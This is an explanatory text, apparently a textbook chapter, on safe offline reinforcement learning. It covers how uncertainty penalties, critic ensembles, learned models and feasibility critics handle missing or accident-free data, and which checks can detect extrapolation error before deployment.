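$$\hat Q_{c,h}(s,a)=\min\Big\{\big(\hat{\mathcal B}_{c,h}\hat V_{c,h+1}\big)(s,a)+\Gamma_h(s,a),\ H-h+1\Big\}.$$

If $\Gamma_h$ is a valid bound for the policy under evaluation, the estimated cost is at least as high as the true cost, so a policy whose estimate is within the limit meets the limit, with probability at least $1-\xi$. This holds even with poor coverage, but with no data every estimate is at its maximum and no policy passes. A safe policy's estimate may exceed its true cost by up to twice the penalties it collects, so whether it can pass depends on coverage. The wide gate has a true rate of 0.05 and the limit is 0.1, so it is sure to pass only once the penalty is 0.025 or less. With a penalty of $0.5/\sqrt n$, that takes 400 records.

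### What counts as evidence

In the linear case, Jin and colleagues describe each state-action pair by a list of features $\phi$ and set

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\text{records}}\phi\,\phi^\top.$$

The penalty is large when the pair's features point in a direction that few records share. When every pair has its own feature, as in a table, the penalty reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a pair with $N$ records.

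The penalty depends heavily on the choice of features. The table below applies the formula to the crate example, treating every swerve to the left as −10 degrees and every swerve to the right as 10 degrees. In one column, each angle has its own feature. In the other, the critic fits a straight line, using a constant and a tenth of the angle as features. Penalties are in units of $\beta$.

| Steering angle | Records | Separate features | Straight line |
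|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 995 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10° | 5 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0° | none | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25° | none | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With separate features, the penalty is moderate where data is scarce and largest where it is missing. With a straight-line fit, driving into the crate gets half the penalty of swerving right, because records on both sides determine the line's height in the middle. The penalty would be valid if cost changed linearly with the angle, but the crate makes that assumption false. A neural network learns its own features during training, so an engineer cannot easily check whether the assumption holds.

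The scale $\beta$ is also hard to set. The theorem for linear problems makes it proportional to the number of features but leaves one constant unspecified. With that constant set to 1 and 95 per cent confidence, $\beta$ for the depot's 21 gates would be so large that the wide gate's penalty would fall to 0.1 only after about 900,000 passages. Engineers therefore tune $\beta$ and give up the theorem's guarantee.

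### Many critics instead of one

Deep methods usually estimate uncertainty from disagreement. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train $N$ critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Their method, SAC-N, uses the lowest of the $N$ estimates both in the Bellman target and when it updates the policy. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average

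$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{j\le N}Q_j\Big]\approx m-c(N)\,\sigma,\qquad c(N)=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The multiplier $c(N)$ is 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500.

At junction D, suppose the critics average 5 for the recorded left turn, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 for the untried right turn, with a standard deviation of 4. With two critics, the lowest estimate averages 4.7 for the left turn and 7.6 for the right, so the car would still turn right into the dead end. With ten critics, the averages are 4.2 and 3.8, so the car would turn left. For cost, the method would take the highest estimate, about $m+c(N)\sigma$. If the critics average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, this is 9.2 with two critics and 11.1 with ten, so only the larger ensemble would rule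 out the action at a limit of 10.

An and colleagues found that the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training on a simulated running robot. On 18 robot datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5 points, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for the same algorithm with its usual two critics. But SAC-N sometimes needed far more critics, including 500 on one Hopper dataset. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reduces the number needed by training on larger batches of records.

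Large ensembles are necessary partly because critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If every critic extrapolates stopping distances in a straight line from the recorded speeds, they all underestimate the distance at 180 km/h by about 26 metres. Because they agree, there is no penalty.

An and colleagues prove a local version of this. If the critics agree at a recorded action and their slopes nearly match, they also continue to agree along some direction away from the data. Their improved method, EDAC, penalises similar slopes. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper datasets, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500. Its average score was 85.2. The difference between the methods was larger on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen with a robotic hand, where EDAC scored 52.1, SAC-N scored 9.5, and a policy that copied the data scored 25.8.

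Agreement is also a problem where data are scarce. All the critics are trained on the same four clean passages through a gateway, so they can all fit a cost of zero there. Training each critic on a different random sample of the records would not help, since any passages drawn from those four would also be clean. Some disagreement may remain because rare records have little influence on training, but its size need not reflect the probability that the four passages were clean only by chance.

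### Lack of data and randomness

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more records can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so it remains no matter how many records there are. At the wide gate, the outcome of the next passage is uncertain, but 1,000 records leave little doubt about the average. At a gateway with only four recorded passages, all clean, the average is very uncertain even though the recorded outcomes do not vary.

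Confusing the two makes a method cautious about the wrong actions. The standard deviation of the recorded outcomes is 0.22 at the wide gate and 0 at the clean gateway. A method that added half of this to the estimated cost would raise the wide gate to 0.16, above the limit of 0.1, and leave the gateway at 0. The van would use the gateway, and further records of the wide gate would not change that. A limit on expected cost already allows for random accidents, so the added penalty counts them twice. A designer who wants to avoid rare disasters may have good reason to penalise randomness, but doing so imposes a different limit from the one in a CMDP.

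Epistemic uncertainty can remain even when the dataset is large. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of an operator deciding when to replace an ageing machine. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little data about old machines.

Randomness does affect how many records are enough. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a penalty that uses the estimated variance of the outcomes instead of their full possible range. In its simplest form, $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, this penalty is 0.007 at the wide gate, while $0.5/\sqrt n$ gives 0.016. But at the clean gateway the estimated variance is zero and so is the penalty, so a valid bound needs another term that depends only on the number of records.

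### Uncertainty sets in place of the minimum

Chenreddy and Delage argue that ensembles often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and that taking the minimum for each action separately ignores how the critics' errors are related. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 10 and 2, and another assigns them 2 and 10. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action, so it values both actions at 2, and therefore also values a policy that chooses evenly between them at 2, even though each critic's estimate for that policy is 6.

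The ERSAC method builds a set of plausible value lists for the actions in each state and evaluates the policy on the worst list. If the set is a box around the critics' estimates, ERSAC reproduces SAC-N. The alternatives are the convex hull of the estimates, which gives 6 in this example, and an ellipsoid based on their averages and correlations. An ellipsoid that covered 90 per cent of the estimates did better than one that covered all of them. In the table below, a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. The datasets for the two smallest problems hold ten steps for every state.

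| Task and dataset | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid (90%) | Data policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| Machine replacement, 10 per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | 93 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 | 89 |

The gains are largest when data are scarce, although on two of the small datasets every version did worse than the policy that collected the data. These tests all measured reward, and none had a cost limit. With the same critics, the hull is never more cautious than the box, so its advantage comes from removing pessimism. Removing pessimism may improve reward but leave too small a safety margin for cost.

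Another version of ERSAC comes closer to covering both errors. It replaces the ensemble with an *epinet*, a single network that takes a list of random numbers as an extra input and gives a different estimate for each list. Training adds noise to the target of every record, with a different pattern for each list. The noise partly cancels over many records, so if the network fits each action separately, the spread of its estimates is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A noise scale of 0.5 gives a spread of about 0.25 after four clean passages and 0.025 after 400. The network also contains a fixed random part that training can offset only where there are data, so the estimates still differ elsewhere. Chenreddy and Delage found that the epinet usually matched or beat the ensemble with less computation. The noise scale and the fixed part are still design choices, and a network that generalises too smoothly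 can still show too little spread where data are missing.

### Calibrating caution on held-out records

A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, sets the scale with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses errors on held-out data to find a threshold that new errors will rarely exceed. UNIQ builds on IQL and works as follows:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the records and trains several value functions on the rest.
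2. For each held-out record, it measures how far the average value function is from satisfying the Bellman equation.
3. It takes a high percentile $\hat q$ of these errors and divides the disagreement in each state, $\sigma(s)$, by it.
4. Where the result is high, it lowers IQL's setting $\tau$, so that the value of the state depends less on its best-looking actions. It also subtracts $\kappa\,\sigma(s')$ from the value of the next state in the critic's targets.

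UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine robot datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. Upadhyay estimates that UNIQ used about a tenth of EDAC's memory. These tests also measured only reward.

The right amount of caution varied widely, so Upadhyay set $\kappa$ separately for each task. On a Hopper dataset of mixed quality, the score was 58.1 with $\kappa=0$ and 13.7 with $\kappa=1$. Removing the division by $\hat q$ lowered the full method's score on that dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. In the main results, the score on the same dataset is 101.6, averaged over three runs instead of one, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the run or on when in training it is measured.

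The conformal guarantee is also limited. It ensures that a new record from the same dataset will exceed the threshold with at most a chosen probability, say 10 per cent. The swerves to the right make up only 0.5 per cent of the crate records, so the guarantee could hold even if the estimates were wrong for every one of them. It no longer applies once a new policy changes which states occur. UNIQ measures disagreement by state, not by action. A thousand drivers met the crate, so the value functions will probably agree there. UNIQ would then raise $\tau$ and give the five lucky swerves more weight.

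Upadhyay reports a separate measure of randomness, the difference between the value functions at $\tau=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$. This difference also depends on which actions the drivers took. At the crate, it is about 0.2 when the critic gives the swerves values of 5 and 10, even though those values are already averages with no randomness left in them. UNIQ uses the measure only for diagnosis, so this flaw does not affect the policy.

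### Penalties from learned models

Model-based methods learn a model that predicts the next state, then train the policy partly on experience simulated with that model. MOPO trains several models and lowers the reward in proportion to the spread of their predictions. MOReL applies a very large penalty when the models' predictions differ too much. Both penalties depend on uncertainty about the next state.

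*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduced the penalties of all methods that penalize model uncertainty to zero. Performance collapsed on most tasks, although it should have improved with a perfect model.

The cause was the short length of the simulations. To keep model errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. Some states can appear only at the last step. Their values enter the targets for earlier states, but training never updates them, so the policy can learn to reach states whose values are falsely high. In the runs that Sims and colleagues examined, the simulated rewards stayed below 10, while rewards of about 100 million would be needed to explain the critic's values. They conclude that the older penalties worked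 mainly by accidentally suppressing this error. Their method applies pessimism to the critics' values instead.

A cost critic could fail in the same way. If simulations last five steps and a car hits a lorry on the sixth, the critic can miss the collision even if the model is perfect.

### How far one signal goes in practice

Ensembles protect best against untried actions when the data are varied. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) trained 64 critics on a large AntMaze dataset and scored 72.6, compared with 39.6 for IQL. But on narrow datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour, their method could need an extra penalty like CQL's. They believe that critics cannot make accurate predictions about poor actions if the data contain none. Logs of careful drivers also lack poor actions, so an ensemble trained on them may be least reliable for the dangerous actions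 that a designer most wants it to recognise.

It also matters whether the critics share targets. In SAC-N, every critic learns from the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can make estimates too optimistic, because lowering a target at one point can raise a critic's estimate at another. In 221 of 1,000 small random simulations, the penalty raised at least one value. With a shared cost target, the same effect would lower some cost estimates. Their method gives each critic its own targets and applies the penalty only afterwards. The same algorithm failed completely on the harder mazes when its critics shared targets.

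Whether an uncertainty estimate guards against interpolation error depends on what causes the error. On the bend where tyres lose grip at 65 km/h, suppose each critic fits all the records but places the jump in cost at a random speed between 64 and 74 km/h. At 66 km/h, each critic has a one in five chance of predicting a crash, so the highest of ten estimates predicts one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for two critics. If all ten critics fit the same straight line, the ensemble adds nothing. At a gateway with four clean passages, an ordinary ensemble adds little, and the method needs a count or noisy targets like those of the epinet.

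Meeting a cost limit also requires a penalty of the right size, which an offline learner cannot check by trying the policy. An and colleagues needed five critics or fewer on some datasets and 500 on another. For the same disagreement among critics, going from ten critics to 500 nearly doubles the penalty, which could determine whether a policy meets its cost limit.

Some evidence comes from tests with actual cost limits. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) take the highest estimate from an ensemble of cost critics and make actions less likely if that estimate exceeds the remaining budget. Across five benchmarks, the average cost was no higher than an earlier safe method's, and reward was higher in four. The policy stayed within most of the budgets tested, with violations mainly at budgets close to zero. The setting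 is easier than ordinary offline learning because the agent keeps observing the results of its own actions after deployment and adapts to them. Even so, Kwon and colleagues treat the estimate as a soft warning, not a guarantee that an action is safe.

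## What can be done when the data contain no accidents?

Careful data collection can leave a cost critic with no examples of harm to learn from. When engineers record a robot or a test car, they step in if a collision looks likely, so the log ends before any harm occurs. Every recorded step then has a cost of 0, and a critic that predicts zero cost everywhere fits the data perfectly. With that critic, the estimated cost stays below any positive limit, the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero, and training optimizes the policy for reward alone.

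This is extrapolation error, and a longer log doesn't help if the engineers step in every time, because it still contains no collisions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may also prevent a collision by changing the robot's position or its surroundings. If someone pulls an obstacle away at the last moment and the log doesn't record it, the data show a dangerous approach that ended without a collision.

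### States that are safe now but past saving

Suppose a test car drives at 72 km/h towards a parked lorry, with no room to swerve. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 28.6 metres to stop. When it is 20 metres from the lorry, it has hit nothing and its cost is 0, but even with full braking it will hit the lorry at 39 km/h. To stop in time, it had to start braking at least 0.43 seconds earlier. Xue and colleagues call such a state *safe-yet-infeasible*: it meets the constraint now, but no sequence of actions can prevent a later violation. At 36 km/h the car could stop in 7.1 metres, so the same position would be feasible.

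Roboticists have a similar concept, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced it, defines it as a state from which the robot eventually collides whatever trajectory it follows. The region made up of these states grows with the square of the robot's speed, according to a textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*.

An engineer with a good model of the vehicle can search a log for states in which a collision was already unavoidable. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) takes the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic as given and solves an optimisation problem to find out whether the car had any collision-free path left. The method works without a recorded crash, but it requires equations for the car's motion and a definition of a collision, neither of which is in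 the log.

### Tracking the worst violation to come

The *feasible set* contains all states with $V_h^*(s)\le 0$. An ordinary cost critic is poorly suited to finding this set because costs are never negative. A feasible state therefore has a value of exactly 0, and the slightest overestimate makes it look infeasible. The violation measure $h$ can be negative, so values can fall on either side of 0 and a small error need not change how a state is classified.

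Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control engineering, supplies the matching Bellman update. It tracks the worst future violation instead of adding up costs:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

The maximum keeps the worst violation on the path, and the minimum assumes the safest actions from the next state onwards. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that Fisac and colleagues added the discount $\gamma$ in 2019 because the undiscounted update isn't a contraction, so repeating it may not lead to a single answer. For example, a critic that predicts a violation of 1,000 in every state satisfies the undiscounted equation. With $\gamma$ below 1, there is only one solution, and it approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

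However, a low discount factor can make a state look feasible even when a future violation is unavoidable. Let $h$ be −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. If a violation is unavoidable in exactly $k$ steps, the update gives the current state a value of $-1+26\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this value is positive up to 324 steps before the violation, but with $\gamma=0.9$, it is positive only up to 30 steps before.

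This update can use one recorded collision to mark many of the states that led to it as infeasible. If the log contains no collisions, $h$ is never positive, so no combination of maxima, minima and averages of its values can be positive. The update then classifies every recorded state as feasible, including the one where the car is 20 metres from the lorry.

### Simulating the missing accidents

Xue and colleagues designed PROCO to supply the missing examples of violations. It extends existing offline methods and needs a written description of what counts as unsafe. It works in four steps.

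1. It trains seven models to predict the next state from the recorded steps and keeps the five that do best on held-out records.
2. A language model writes a cost function, a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The prompt explains the constraint and what each number in the observation means. It also asks for caution, so that states close to a violation count as unsafe too.
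3. Starting from recorded states, the learned models simulate what would happen if the current policy acted with some random noise added. PROCO keeps only the simulations that the cost function labels as violations. In the standard version, each simulation lasts one step.
4. The feasibility critic learns from both recorded and simulated steps. For simulated steps it uses the worst of the five predicted next states. The reward critic and the policy train only on recorded steps, so the simulations affect the policy only through the feasibility estimates.

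One simulated step can be enough if it reaches a violation, because the reachability update then carries that violation back along the recorded steps. At 72 km/h the car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if the engineers always intervene 15 metres from the lorry, a single simulated step of a tenth of a second won't reach it. But if the cost function counts any gap under 16 metres as unsafe, a simulated step from 17 to 15 metres ends in a violation.

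PROCO also relabels the recorded states with the cautious cost function. This moves the safety boundary into the range of the data, so the critic has records on both sides. The drawback is that a car slowly pulling up to park 10 metres behind the lorry now counts as unsafe.

To control how cautious the function is, an automatic check tests whether it flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe records. If it fails, the language model receives the result and writes a new version, with at most ten queries in total. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first version used that exact distance and flagged 2 per cent of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the last used 0.45 metres.

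For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first program was 5 per cent stricter than the description but still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The robot's observations give its speed only at the end of each step, and it can move faster in between. The final program used a margin of 15 per cent. This gap in the verbal description was found using real violations, so Xue and colleagues' main tests relied on a few recorded ones.

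### How much the simulations help

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 12 in navigation and five with speed limits. They deleted all the unsafe data but kept safe states, some closer to becoming unsafe than others. They added PROCO to three methods, FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. LSPC maximises reward within a learned set of safe actions, and CAPS chooses among several candidate actions to suit the cost limit. The table gives average reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit, then the number of tasks within the limit.

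| Method | Without PROCO | Tasks within limit | With PROCO | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.36 / 4.44 | 0 | – | – |
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |

Without violations in the data, FISOR was more dangerous than copying the behavior in the data, because it had no basis for treating any state as infeasible and maximized reward everywhere. Even when Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's cost was about seven times the limit. With PROCO, it was about 0.75 times the limit.

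These results look worse than those of Li, Misra and colleagues, who also deleted costly steps but found generally low costs. Their algorithms' pessimism about leaving the recorded states may explain part of the difference.

PROCO gives up a lot of reward for safety. With FISOR, its reward was below 0.1 on seven of the 12 navigation tasks, on a scale where 0 matches the worst recorded trajectory. Some of these policies may be safe mainly because they do very little.

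Most of the fall in cost came from the cautious cost function. Relabelling the records, without adding simulations, cut the average cost from 10.70 to 1.27 times the limit. Adding simulations reduced it to 0.60 and raised the number of tasks within the limit from 7 to 15. Without the request for caution in the prompt, the full method averaged 1.51 times the limit.

### When the learned model is wrong

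PROCO's first guarantee assumes that the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions, and that every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the critic then recognises every infeasible state. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that learned models rarely meet the first condition. They therefore give a second bound, which allows an error of $\delta$ per step:

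$$\bar Q_h(s,a)\ \ge\ h_{\min}+\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-h_{\min}-t\,K\,\delta\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps to the state where the expected violation is highest, $h_{\min}$ is the value of $h$ in safe states, and $K$ measures how much the expected violation can change when the distribution of states changes. The critic detects the danger if the right-hand side is positive. Suppose $h$ is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, $\gamma=0.99$, and a violation is certain to occur. The right-hand side then stays positive for errors up to 0.96 if the violation is one step away, but only up to 0.19 if it is five steps away. A cautious boundary helps because it reduces the number of steps to the violation.

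The bound is also somewhat too optimistic. Xue and colleagues define $\delta$ as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their proof uses it as a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any set of next states. A divergence of 0.01 allows a distance of about 0.07.

In the experiments, extending the simulations from one step to five raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41 times the limit. The harm occurred in the navigation tasks, where the models were poor because the dynamics are harder to learn. All five speed-limit tasks stayed within the limit.

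When the data contain no accidents, testing a model on held-out records doesn't show how accurately it simulates them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the data didn't show the car entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next image. A safety critic trained on such simulations would learn that the region is harmless. Seo and colleagues therefore also count any transition with high model uncertainty as a failure.

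PROCO is less prone to false escapes because it discards simulations without a violation. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO never changes a recorded state from infeasible to feasible, however inaccurate the models are. But if the models fail to predict an accident, the state before it can keep its original "feasible" label.

### Learning the boundary from recorded violations

FISOR and V-OCBF are designed for data that include violations. FISOR comes from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. It learns $V_h$ with a reversed form of IQL, which leans towards the lowest violation among the recorded actions and so never queries an untried action in training. A diffusion policy then imitates the recorded actions with the weights

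$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}\exp\big(\alpha_1A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf 1\big(Q_h(s,a)\le0\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)\le0,\\[2pt]\exp\big(-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

Relative to the state's learned values, $A_r$ measures how much more reward an action leads to, and $A_h$ measures how much worse a violation it leads to. In feasible states the policy favours high-reward actions among those that keep it feasible, and in infeasible states it favours the least harmful action. If the data contain no violations, the infeasible case should never apply and the feasible case excludes no actions, which leaves plain reward-weighted imitation.

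When the data included violations, FISOR met the cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. When Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary cost critic to find the feasible region on eight of them, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and the cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12 times the limit. When they removed the objective for infeasible states on six car tasks, the average cost rose from 0.53 to 4.09. Records of what happens in dangerous states therefore help limit harm as well as locate the boundary.

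FISOR still extrapolates when it acts. It generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated violation. Some candidates may be far from any recorded action, and picking the lowest of 16 estimates favours underestimates.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a *barrier function* $B$, which is positive in feasible states and negative in infeasible ones. An engineer supplies a safety function $\ell$, such as the distance to the edge of an obstacle or the speed limit minus the current speed. For each recorded step from $x$ to $x'$, training moves $B(x)$ towards

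$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\{\ell(x),\,B(x')\},$$

with extra weight on high targets, so that the barrier reflects the safer recorded choices. At run time another controller proposes an action. An optimiser changes it as little as possible to find an action $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)+\kappa\big(B(x)\big)\ge0.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are a learned model of how the vehicle moves, and $\kappa$ lets $B$ fall faster when the vehicle is further from danger.

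On a task where a vehicle steers around an obstacle, V-OCBF completed 98.28 per cent of episodes safely, compared with 95.78 per cent for FISOR and 48.92 per cent for copying. The data came from 1,500 runs with random steering and random starting points. About 3 per cent of those starting points would lie inside the obstacle, so the data included real examples of unsafe states.

When Tayal and colleagues trained the barrier itself on the learned model, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.64 per cent. They attribute the drop to actions outside the data, for which the model gave poor targets. This doesn't contradict PROCO's results, because V-OCBF already had recorded violations to learn from. Simulation therefore added errors without supplying data that V-OCBF lacked.

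V-OCBF extrapolates at run time, because the optimiser may choose any permitted action and uses the learned model to predict its effect. The data from random steering covered the whole range of actions, but a log of careful drivers would contain few hard swerves. The barrier can also be too optimistic in a random environment because V-OCBF, unlike IQL, doesn't average over an action's outcomes before favouring high values. A lucky outcome can therefore make a poor action look good.

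### Knowledge that has to come from outside

Suppose two test tracks produce identical logs, in which every driver stops 15 metres before a large paper screen. One screen hides a concrete wall, and the other hides open road. No algorithm can determine from the logs which track is dangerous, so someone has to specify what counts as harm in states that no driver reached. V-OCBF gets this information from $\ell$, and PROCO gets it from the verbal description. Xue and colleagues point out that a human expert could write the cost function in place of the language model.

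The learner also needs an assumption about how the world behaves between the last recorded state and the harm. An engineer can supply equations of motion, or trust a learned model to generalise a short way beyond its data. The alternative is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe, which requires less knowledge but rules out many harmless states. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) explains that such methods can need artificial unsafe samples even in clearly safe regions, and proposes a way to avoid some of these samples.

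People can also judge whole trajectories. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a small number of trajectories marked as undesirable and many unmarked ones, without recorded rewards or costs. Interventions could serve a similar purpose if the log recorded them, since each marks a state that an engineer considered too dangerous to continue from.

A description helps only if the observations contain the quantities it mentions, and PROCO can't yet work from camera images. The description also covers only the hazards someone thought to include. If the description for the crate mentions collisions but not the soft verge, PROCO can teach the policy not to hit the crate, but the five lucky swerves to the right will still look safe.

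## How can one tell which error a policy suffers from?

A policy that always swerves right around the crate and one that drives straight into it can both have an estimated cost of zero. More records from the same drivers would correct the first estimate but not the second. Training logs don't show this difference, but an engineer can often detect it before deployment by comparing the policy's choices with the data.

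### Four checks before deployment

The engineer runs the trained policy on every recorded state and next state, including the next states because the critic's targets depend on the actions chosen there. The easiest check is to measure the distance from each chosen state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. A large distance suggests extrapolation error. To decide what counts as large, the engineer can set some records aside and measure how far each is from the nearest remaining record. If 95 per cent of them are within two degrees, an action eight degrees from the nearest record is unusually far.

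Distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose 1,000 records follow a bell curve in every dimension. In two dimensions, the nearest record to a new point is typically less than 5 per cent as far away as an average record. In 100 dimensions, it is about 80 per cent as far away.

The second check estimates the behaviour policy's density, $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, find the recorded patients most similar to the current one and count how many received each treatment. Their learning algorithm then excludes treatments whose share falls below a threshold. A share near zero is a sign of extrapolation error, but in a large log an action with such a share can still have plenty of records. The estimate is crude for rare actions. With 100 neighbours at the crate, there is a 61 per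 cent chance that none swerved right, which would make a recorded action look unrecorded. In high dimensions the "similar" cases may have little in common, and the result depends on the model. Sun and Tang also tried a neural network, but left it out of their evaluation because the estimates then rested on too few patients.

Checking for interpolation error requires counting the records near each state-action pair the policy chooses. These counts fall quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If an engineer divides each dimension into ten intervals, a million records average one per cell in six dimensions and one per 10,000 cells in ten. Grouping similar states into clusters raises the counts, but the clusters can be arbitrary. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients' measurements into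 100 clusters and trained a treatment policy on them. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

The last check is a bootstrap interval for the cost estimate, a method unrelated to bootstrapping in a critic. The engineer draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded trajectories, with repeats allowed, estimates the policy's cost again, and repeats this hundreds of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For the depot's wide gate, with 50 scrapes in 1,000 passages, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.06. For a gateway with one scrape in four passages, it runs from 0 to 0.75, a clear sign of interpolation error. But for a gateway with four passages and no scrapes, it runs from 0 to 0, because resampling can't add a scrape that isn't in the log. In high-dimensional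 problems, refitted neural critics can also give similar estimates where data are missing, as ensembles do, which makes the interval too narrow.

The table shows the checks applied to the crate example, assuming the five swerves to the right are one degree apart. The true costs are 10 for swerving right and much more for hitting the crate.

| Steering angle | Distance to nearest record | Share of drivers' actions | Records within two degrees | Bootstrap interval for cost |
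|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | almost 0 | 99.5% | 995 | 0 to 0 |
| 10° | 0 | 0.5% | 5 | 0 to 0 |
| 0° | 8° | 0 | none | no records to resample |
| 25° | 13° | 0 | none | no records to resample |

Only the number of nearby records shows whether an estimated accident rate of zero is well founded or due to luck. An exact upper bound on that rate, like those for the clean gateways, should therefore accompany the bootstrap interval.

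None of these checks removes the bias from choosing the action with the lowest estimate. To remove it, the engineer has to split the log, train the policy on one part and estimate its cost on the other. If the optimiser picks a gateway because its first two passages were clean, the other two still have the true scrape rate of 0.2 on average. However, splitting leaves fewer records for training and doesn't help with an action missing from both parts.

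### When 1,000 records count as 10

Importance sampling, which reweights recorded journeys to represent a new policy, gives a measure of how much of the log is relevant to that policy. If journey $i$ has weight $w_i$, the *effective sample size* is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a log contains 1,000 journeys, but only 10 match the new policy's choices. The other 990 get a weight of zero, so the cost estimate uses only those 10. If the 10 have equal weights $w$, the effective sample size is $(10w)^2/(10w^2)=10$. Even if none of them had an accident, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the accident rate is 26 per cent. If one of the 10 has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 3.3. A bootstrap interval is then unreliable, because about 37 per cent of resamples leave out that journey.

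A low effective sample size shows a mismatch between the policy and the data, but not which error follows, because the policy may prefer actions that are rare in the log or actions that are absent from it. A high value can also be misleading. If a policy takes an unrecorded action in one dangerous situation and copies the drivers elsewhere, every logged journey through that situation gets a weight of zero. The remaining journeys can still give a large effective sample size, even though the estimate leaves out the dangerous situation.

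### Treatment policies for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the best doses are uncertain. Hospital records contain many dosing decisions, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they cover only a limited sample of the possible states and treatments.

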